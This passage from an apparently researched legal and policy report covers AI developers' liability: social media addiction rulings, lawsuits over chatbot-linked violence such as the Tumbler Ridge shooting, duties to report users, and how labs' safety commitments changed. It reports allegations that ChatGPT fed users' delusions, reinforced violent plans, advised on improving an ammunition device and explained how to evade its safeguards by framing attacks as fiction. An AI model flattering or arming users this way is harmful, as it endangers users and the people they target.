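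Kuhl later stated her rule on Section 230 in a ruling on expert witnesses, quoted in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). Under that rule, a company is not liable for allowing certain content to appear, but it may be liable if it designed or operated the platform negligently and that design or operation was a substantial factor in the harm.

Gonzalez Rogers also separates design from content, but she draws the line elsewhere. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the design complaints she has allowed and those she considers barred by Section 230 or the First Amendment. They include these:

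| Allowed | Barred |
|---|---|
| No robust age checks | Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers |
| No option for users to limit their own sessions | No default limits on sessions |
| No effective parental controls | No blocking during school hours or late at night |
| Accounts that are harder to delete than to create | A feed with no beginning or end |

Some of these distinctions are very fine. A platform can be liable for not offering time limits but not for leaving them switched off. Gonzalez Rogers barred claims about endless feeds, but Kuhl let a jury consider them.

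That jury heard the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Meta, Google and ByteDance asked for summary judgment, arguing that any harm came from what she had watched. Kuhl refused in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). K.G.M. had testified that endless scrolling and YouTube's autoplay had harmed her, and Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the features or the videos caused the harm.

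TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Kuhl denied both companies a new trial in June and that both appealed in July. A jury in New Mexico separately found that Meta had misled users about its platform's safety, according to Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*

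School districts have had mixed results. In February 2026, Gonzalez Rogers denied the companies summary judgment against the schools of Breathitt County, Kentucky, which claim $2.2 million to $3.0 million for staff time lost to students' compulsive use. The schools did not have to separate the effects of the features they could sue over from those of the protected features. But Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four other districts' negligence and nuisance claims.

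The companies also tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's Section 230 rulings before trial. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that it did not yet have jurisdiction, because Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 2,400 suits that could proceed as a result. The Ninth Circuit did not decide how Section 230 applies to them. A chatbot company that loses on Section 230 early in a federal court in the Ninth Circuit may therefore have to go through discovery and a trial before it can appeal, which is a strong reason to settle.

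Meta settled with a group of states that same month. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of the attorneys general's claims resembled those against Meta.

### One eating disorder, two complaints

The complaint that Kuhl considered in 2023 shows how lawyers can plead the same harm in two ways. Teenagers said they had developed eating disorders while using the platforms, and blamed posts that glorified thinness and an advertisement that directed viewers to websites promoting anorexia. They also alleged that girls who spent longer on the apps were more likely to develop disordered eating, and that the companies had designed the apps to keep them there, with filters that made their faces and bodies look thinner. Section 230 bars the claim about content where other people wrote the posts,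 but the claim about design can go to a jury, even though it involves the same illness and much of the same evidence.

Kuhl distinguishes a feature's effects from those of the content by asking whether the feature affects users whatever content they see. For example, an endless feed could keep a child awake until three in the morning even if it showed only gardening videos.

The distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot. Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks one to help her eat less, and it praises her as she cuts down to 600 calories a day. Her parents could complain about the replies themselves, or they could say that the company failed to check her age, set no limit on her sessions and trained the model to agree with its users. The complaints about the age check and the session limit pass Kuhl's test easily, but the complaint about the tendency to agree does not, because that tendency is harmless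 in a conversation about gardening and people can detect it only by reading what the model wrote.

Goldman thinks no app has a real line between design and content, since a company expresses itself through its design and no one can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. That seems overstated for a feature like a time limit. He also argued in 2025 that the First Amendment forbids compulsory age checks, so leaving them out cannot be a defect. The Supreme Court weakened that argument that June, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages. But his criticism of the distinction between design and content is strong when applied to a model's flattery and refusals, which are central to the Raines' case against OpenAI.

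Chatbot plaintiffs need this distinction less than social media plaintiffs do. K.G.M. needed it to avoid Section 230, because other people had made the videos she watched. If courts follow Seeborg and treat a model's output as the company's own, the girl's parents can sue over the words themselves, and the First Amendment is the only obstacle.

Plaintiffs can answer the free-speech defence by pointing to decisions the company made before the conversation began, such as rewarding the model for keeping users talking or skipping tests of how it handles eating disorders. The company will reply that a duty not to praise starvation is still a rule about what the model may say. That is true, but a doctor who praised a patient for starving could not defeat a malpractice suit by saying that he was only talking. The comparison works best for personal advice and is weaker for role-play and fiction,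 where the precedents on films and games favour the company.

California procedure may let judges postpone the hardest part of this question. Kuhl explained in 2023 that a court cannot use a demurrer to remove part of a claim, so the whole claim survives if one allegation is sound. A teenager's parents might therefore get a negligence claim past a demurrer by relying on the missing age check alone. This argument would not help the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he died.

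## Claims by victims of a chatbot user's violence

Some chatbot users have attacked other people, and the victims and their families have begun to sue developers too. Their claims are harder to win than claims by users, because the user chose to commit the crime. People ordinarily have no duty to control a stranger's conduct or warn those the stranger may hurt, just as a bystander has no duty to rescue a drowning stranger.

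The rule has exceptions for a defendant who has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, and for one who helped create the danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who sues a defendant for failing to protect her must first establish such an exception. Judges then use the *Rowland* factors only to decide whether to limit the duty. The general duty to strangers therefore helps these victims only if the developer's own conduct put them at risk.

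### The therapist's duty to protect

The best-known special relationship of this sort comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). The law professor Anat Lior recounts the facts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They wanted him confined and notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to avoid her. He later killed her, and her parents sued.

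California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. A warning might be enough, or the therapist might have to do more. Because the court was ruling on a demurrer, it did not decide whether the doctors in the case had been careless.

The court refused to impose the same duty on the campus police. They had known about the threat and briefly held Poddar, but they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. Knowing about a danger is therefore not enough to create a duty to warn of it. This is a serious problem for anyone who sues a developer merely because its staff had read a user's conversations.

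Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court held that a county had no duty to warn a neighbourhood before it released a juvenile offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there. He killed a boy within a day of his release. A 1985 statute then limited California therapists' liability to serious threats of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Under the current version, a therapist satisfies the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that recognise no such duty.

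### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that staff had reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

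On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself.

OpenAI approached the police after the shooting. In its letter to Solomon, it also disclosed the second account and said it had since tightened its rules for referring accounts, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. OpenAI said it would have reported the account it banned in June if the new rules had been in place. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", Newsday reported.

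By apologizing, the company did not concede that it had a legal duty to call the police. British Columbia's Apology Act stops courts there from treating an apology as an admission of fault. US federal courts have no such general rule, so a jury in San Francisco might see Altman's letter. Those courts do, however, bar the use of later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, which would normally keep the new referral rules out of evidence for that purpose.

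The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot three times, filed the first suit in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty attack, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, Gebala and the families of people killed at the school brought seven suits in federal court in San Francisco for negligence, products liability and aiding and abetting the shooting. Gebala also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to prevent users it has banned for violence from returning to ChatGPT and to alert police when its systems identify a real-world risk.

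Thirty more people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for those suits, citing its withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the school district have also since sued, bringing the total in the federal court to 41 by November.

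The September complaints contain the most damaging allegation about OpenAI's decision-making, which the company denies. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported both sides. The main differences between OpenAI's account and the plaintiffs' are these:

| Issue | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' view in June 2025 | The company saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral | Reviewers saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling Canadian police |
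| Who made the decision | Global affairs chief Chris Lehane took no part, and the investigators report to strategy chief Jason Kwon | Lehane, or someone under him, overruled the safety team, and Altman ratified the decision |
| The second account | The company learned of it only after the shooting | The company failed to act when the shooter returned |
| ChatGPT's replies | The company bans the use of its tools for violence and has since improved replies to people in distress | GPT-4o reinforced and elaborated violent thoughts instead of challenging them |

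The plaintiffs make the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", which means they believe it but cannot yet prove it from direct knowledge. Discovery would show who wrote what in June 2025. OpenAI is meanwhile resisting an inquiry into the same events by British Columbia's privacy commissioner. In October it asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's order to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

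In September OpenAI argued that the American suits belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, which is one of two reasons it has given the federal court to end them. It said courts there are "best suited" to judge questions of local policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful-death law could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs.

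On 18 November OpenAI argued that the suits fail no matter which court hears them, because it had no duty to warn and the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

The only reported ruling in these cases by early December was about the chat logs. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them and ordered them released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found no compelling reason to keep them secret. She did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty or had been careless.

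### Whether monitoring creates a duty

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in October that OpenAI owed a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*, because ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law.

That is true, but judges created special relationships and can recognise new ones. In 2018 California's Supreme Court held that universities have one with their students, in a suit by a UCLA student whom a classmate had stabbed in a laboratory. *Nally*, the case about the church counsellors, is a better precedent for OpenAI, because there the same court declined to extend therapists' duties even to people who counselled in person.

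OpenAI also had less control than a therapist, who can start the process of confining a dangerous patient. OpenAI was able to close Van Rootselaar's account and did so.

The plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI monitored conversations deliberately, employing investigators to assess threats and maintaining a procedure for referring users to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, says that mental health and behavioural experts help it with difficult cases. But the campus police in *Tarasoff* were also professionals who had assessed a threat, and they owed Tarasoff no duty. The families might do better to rely on negligent undertaking, by arguing that OpenAI took on the job of screening for violence and did it badly.

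The lack of a named target is another obstacle. *Thompson* would probably defeat a claim that OpenAI should have warned the pupils, unless the conversations pointed to their school. But the families' main complaint is that OpenAI did not tell the police, who do not need a victim's name to visit a suspect. The *Thompson* court worried that public warnings would be useless because a whole neighbourhood can't stay on guard, which hardly applies to a call to the police.

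The exception for people who help create a danger gives the plaintiffs a better argument. If ChatGPT encouraged the shooter or helped her prepare, OpenAI's product made the danger worse, and the plaintiffs don't need to show a special relationship. *Weirum*, the case about the radio contest, rested on this reasoning. In 2019, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit held that a website's operator owed no duty to a man who died after buying fentanyl-laced heroin from another user. The site's recommendations and email alerts treated all content alike and had not created the risk. OpenAI is easier to blame than that operator because ChatGPT wrote the replies.

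The strength of this argument depends on what is in the chat logs. *Mother Jones* magazine, citing unnamed sources, has reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her how to improve it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If this is confirmed by the logs, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it merely failed to prevent a crime.

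OpenAI's free-speech defence threatens the claim that ChatGPT's replies made the shooting more likely, because the defence concerns what ChatGPT wrote. It has little bearing on the claim that OpenAI's staff should have called the police, since that claim would be the same if ChatGPT's replies had been faultless. However, the plaintiffs have more trouble establishing a duty on this second claim.

### The Florida State University shooting

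A woman is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting.

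The clearest difference between the Florida case and Tumbler Ridge is what OpenAI knew. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI admits that its staff reviewed the account and considered calling the police, so it can argue that they misjudged what they saw but can't deny that they saw it. If nobody at OpenAI had looked at the Florida gunman's conversations before the attack, the plaintiff has to argue that the company should have been looking, or that ChatGPT's design was dangerous regardless of whether anyone was monitoring it.

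The two kinds of claim also differ in what must be foreseeable. For a design claim, it is enough that OpenAI could foresee that some users would plan shootings. OpenAI could hardly deny this, since it screens for violence and bans users for it. Judge Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* would help the Florida plaintiff here, because it bases the duty on a general, foreseeable risk that a company can control. For a failure-to-warn claim, OpenAI must have been able to foresee this particular danger from this particular user.

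Even the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have some difficulty on that point, because eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. OpenAI can argue that a threat carried out so much later was not imminent. The plaintiffs can answer that imminence was the wrong test, since police have time to prevent an attack that is months away.

In both cases OpenAI can also argue that the gunman's crime breaks the legal connection between the company's conduct and the deaths. The plaintiffs can reply, like the families in the suicide cases, that the act was the very danger the company should have guarded against. That reply is strong in the Tumbler Ridge case if OpenAI carelessly ignored signs of a planned shooting. In the Florida case, its strength will depend on what the gunman asked and how ChatGPT answered.

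The plaintiffs must also prove that reasonable care would have saved lives. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects causation to be the deciding issue in claims over chatbot violence. The Tumbler Ridge families have to show that the police would probably have acted effectively on a warning in 2025. The police might not have, since Poddar's doctors called the police in *Tarasoff* and that did not prevent the killing. The Florida plaintiff has to show that different answers from ChatGPT would have stopped a man who could have looked for the same information elsewhere. Discussing the Tumbler Ridge suits, Goldman told NPR that the cause of an atrocity "is often not clear" (*Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026)).

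A developer may also owe less if a court assigns part of the fault to the attacker. In a 1991 case about an assault in a bar's car park, a California appeals court let the jury assign 75% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the bar, which then owed only a fifth of the damages for pain and suffering. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 1997 to let a careless business reduce its damages by assigning part of the fault to a gunman. A victim could therefore recover far more from a developer in one state than in the other.

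### A murder-suicide and a stalker

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at the home they shared in Connecticut, and then killed himself. That December, First County Bank sued OpenAI on behalf of Adams's estate in San Francisco Superior Court, and Emily Lyons sued the company on behalf of Soelberg's estate in federal court. Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain and that his mother was trying to kill him.

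OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit because it was so similar to the state one. Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He decided only that the two cases could run in parallel, not whether either estate had a valid claim.

Seeborg's reasons still bear on claims by victims. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew or should have known about. OpenAI might have had good reason to know that ChatGPT could deepen a user's suicidal thoughts before it had reason to know that the chatbot could turn a user against his family. In that case, evidence about earlier suicides would help Soelberg's estate more than his mother's.

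Adams's estate does not need to prove a special relationship if it can prove that ChatGPT built up the delusion that led to her death. Unlike the Tumbler Ridge families, it is not relying on a warning that staff ignored. It will have to show how much ChatGPT added to an illness that Soelberg already had.

A stalking victim in California, suing as Jane Doe, has alleged facts closer to *Tarasoff*. She says that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and produced false clinical reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, but that a human reviewer judged this a mistake and restored the account the next day, although the logs contained the names of people he was targeting. She also says that she reported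 him to OpenAI and that the company did nothing.

Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) lists negligent entrustment as its first claim. Under this doctrine, someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it may be liable for the resulting harm. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The claim fits the plaintiff's allegation that OpenAI restored the user's account after its own system had flagged him. She would not have to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with him, but a judge would have to accept that a chatbot account can be a dangerous thing in the same sense as a car.

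OpenAI said that it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. Doe sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This was an emergency order, and Kahn did not find that OpenAI owed Doe a duty or had broken one. The order does show that a court can give a threatened person something more useful than damages, with little burden on the company.

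### Objections to a duty to report

Many people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and a duty to report could discourage them. Justice Clark made the same objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, predicting that patients would avoid treatment or withhold information, and that untreated patients would be more violent. Lior thinks the objection is weaker for AI companies because, unlike therapists, they owe users no strict duty of confidentiality. This argument is uncomfortable because the users with the most to hide may not know how little protection they have, and lawmakers could strengthen that protection.

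A narrow duty is a better answer. Lior suggests limiting it to conversations that automated systems have already flagged as dangerous. If staff have also read the conversation, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, the user has already lost some privacy, and the remaining question is whether the company should also tell the police. OpenAI accepts in its present policy that it sometimes should. American privacy law doesn't prevent this. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it lets companies disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

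False alarms are a more difficult problem, because very few users are planning an attack. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack, and that an automated system flags 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- Planners flagged: 90% × 500 = 450
- Other users flagged: 0.1% × 500 million = about 500,000

About one flag in 1,100 is correct. If human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false flags and keep 90% of the correct ones, they will report 405 planners and 5,000 other people to the police. Roughly 12 of every 13 reports would concern someone who was writing a thriller, venting or unwell. An armed police visit can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. Lior adds that predicting violence is hard even for trained therapists, let alone for a company's moderators.

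Negligence law does not require accurate predictions, though. Under *Tarasoff*, therapists may use reasonable professional judgment, and a mistake visible only in hindsight does not prove negligence. A developer could meet the same standard by training its reviewers, setting a sensible threshold and recording its reasons. It could also give more weight to repeated warnings. In *Gavalas v. Google*, which Lior discusses, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in the five weeks before the son killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account.

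Under such a standard, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would still have to show that the company was careless. A jury could easily find carelessness if trained reviewers recommended a referral and someone outside their team overruled them to protect the company's image. If the reviewers disagreed among themselves and the company made an honest choice, the case would be much closer.

The remaining objection to a duty based on knowledge is that it gives a company a reason to read fewer conversations, because the company becomes responsible for a threat once its staff have read it. Lior replies that courts would probably reject wilful blindness as a defence. That may be optimistic, because a company could encrypt conversations so that its staff could not read them, and many users would welcome this as a privacy feature.

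Liability for creating a danger answers the objection better. A company that released a chatbot able to help plan a shooting, and chose not to monitor it at all, could be negligent for that choice, so ignoring what users do would not protect it from lawsuits. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find but not to search for it, and large platforms search anyway. This offers some further reassurance that companies would not stop looking. Not requiring searches also reduces the risk, which Lior raises, that companies would become agents of government surveillance.

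Judges would take years to work out such a threshold case by case. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants legislators to make reporting mandatory because the companies now judge their own safety systems. Canada's government has so far relied on requests. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Solomon asked OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, points out that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not tell a company what to do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age.

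## What the labs have promised and what they have done

Much of what restrains frontier developers is rules they wrote themselves and can change. OpenAI, for example, wrote its own rule on when to tell the police about a user and has already rewritten it once. Developers' safety commitments are public promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure or holding back a model. A plaintiff may want to cite these promises as evidence of what care a company itself thought reasonable, so both their content and how well the companies have kept them matter.

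### Five sets of promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised to test their own models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share what they learned with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change.

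At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that describe which dangers a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Each company would decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. Most frameworks follow a pattern that Anthropic introduced in 2023, in which a company applies a specified set of safeguards when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar documents. California now requires the largest developers to publish one.

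In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute is the computing power used for training and research.

The newest commitments are in an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

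The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. By 31 December 2026 each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

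These promises differ greatly in how far an outsider could check them:

| Promise | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Yes, by looking for the document |
| Report publicly on new models (White House, 2023) | Yes, though not whether the report is complete |
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (accord) | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
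| Apply safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough (Seoul and the labs' frameworks) | Partly, through the company's own reports or evaluators with inside access |
| Protect unreleased model weights (White House, 2023) | Hardly, because good security is partly secret |
| Give safety research a fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 (OpenAI) | No, because OpenAI did not publish the total |
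| Adopt "robust internal controls" (accord) | No, until someone defines "robust" |

Outsiders cannot even read the terms of some arrangements. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the leading companies agreed to let the government review their most advanced models under a voluntary framework, but the public was not shown the text. In September, ARI (2026), an AI policy group, published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the text.

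According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". On 1 January 2027, anyone will be able to ask each company to name its auditor. The clearest contrast in wording is with the companies' 2023 promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which no date or document could show a company had broken. The auditor promise is more precise, but a company could still keep it by hiring a friendly auditor, showing it very little and publishing nothing.

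The computing-power pledge shows that outsiders may be unable to check a promise even when it includes a number. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute. The pledge covers a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023 and runs until July 2027, so the company could in principle still meet it with a small part of what it uses now. Outsiders could not tell whether it had, and the team the computing power was meant for no longer exists.

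### What the compliance scores measure

The most systematic study of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and used what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 to answer them. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

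The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. High marks can mislead too. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the promises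 changed what companies did, since a company gets the same credit for what it would have done anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades the quality of companies' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ on planning for extreme risks from future systems.

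OpenAI's 83% and its C are compatible, because a company can keep most of its 2023 promises and still fall well short of what these experts consider safe. The grades depend more on judgment than the percentages do. The experts weighed the indicators as they saw fit, and some of them campaign for stricter rules on AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, against building superintelligence. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely discloses little.

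It is easier to judge whether and when a lab published a document. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, but the index found that the company still had not published a framework in 2026, more than a year after the deadline. xAI set itself a deadline of May 2025 for a finished framework but did not publish one until that August. It also released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and did not publish a safety report for it until August.

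Larger companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. *Time* reported that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. In April 2025, OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. Each company relied on a label it had chosen itself, which is a weakness of any promise that covers only "significant" or "frontier" models.

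### How Anthropic's framework changed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the labs' frameworks. It also reviewed its compliance in the first year and listed several shortfalls, including a round of tests finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024, Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval led to rushed, poorer tests.

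In May 2025 the company dropped the requirement that its next level of security stop theft by sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor. It put that level into effect for the first time the same month. An outsider might reasonably have wanted to know whether the company could have met the original standard.

Anthropic made the largest revision to its policy in February 2026, with version 3.0. The first version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. It also moved the promise of security that could stop a powerful state's hackers into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors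 did.

In exchange, Anthropic promised two kinds of publication. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only in-house, and explain why it decided to proceed. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated, non-binding goals, and the company will publicly grade its progress on them. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only in certain circumstances. A later revision also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, ask for a review.

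Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. It said it could no longer tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, because models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and slower laboratory studies finished only after better models had appeared. It added that governments had moved slowly on safety and that one company might not be able to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

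People still disagree about how firm the pause promise was. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, note that the policy always had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, it applied whenever a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one critic replied that the policy had plainly been presented as unconditional. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken.

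Williams and Freund began as critics of the revision but came to think it was better to admit the limits than to retain a promise Anthropic would not follow. They rightly point out that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a costly pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This is a better argument for dropping the pause than for leaving out less demanding promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases especially capable models. Neither promise would have depended much on what competitors did.

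### How OpenAI's framework changed

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Under it, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical.

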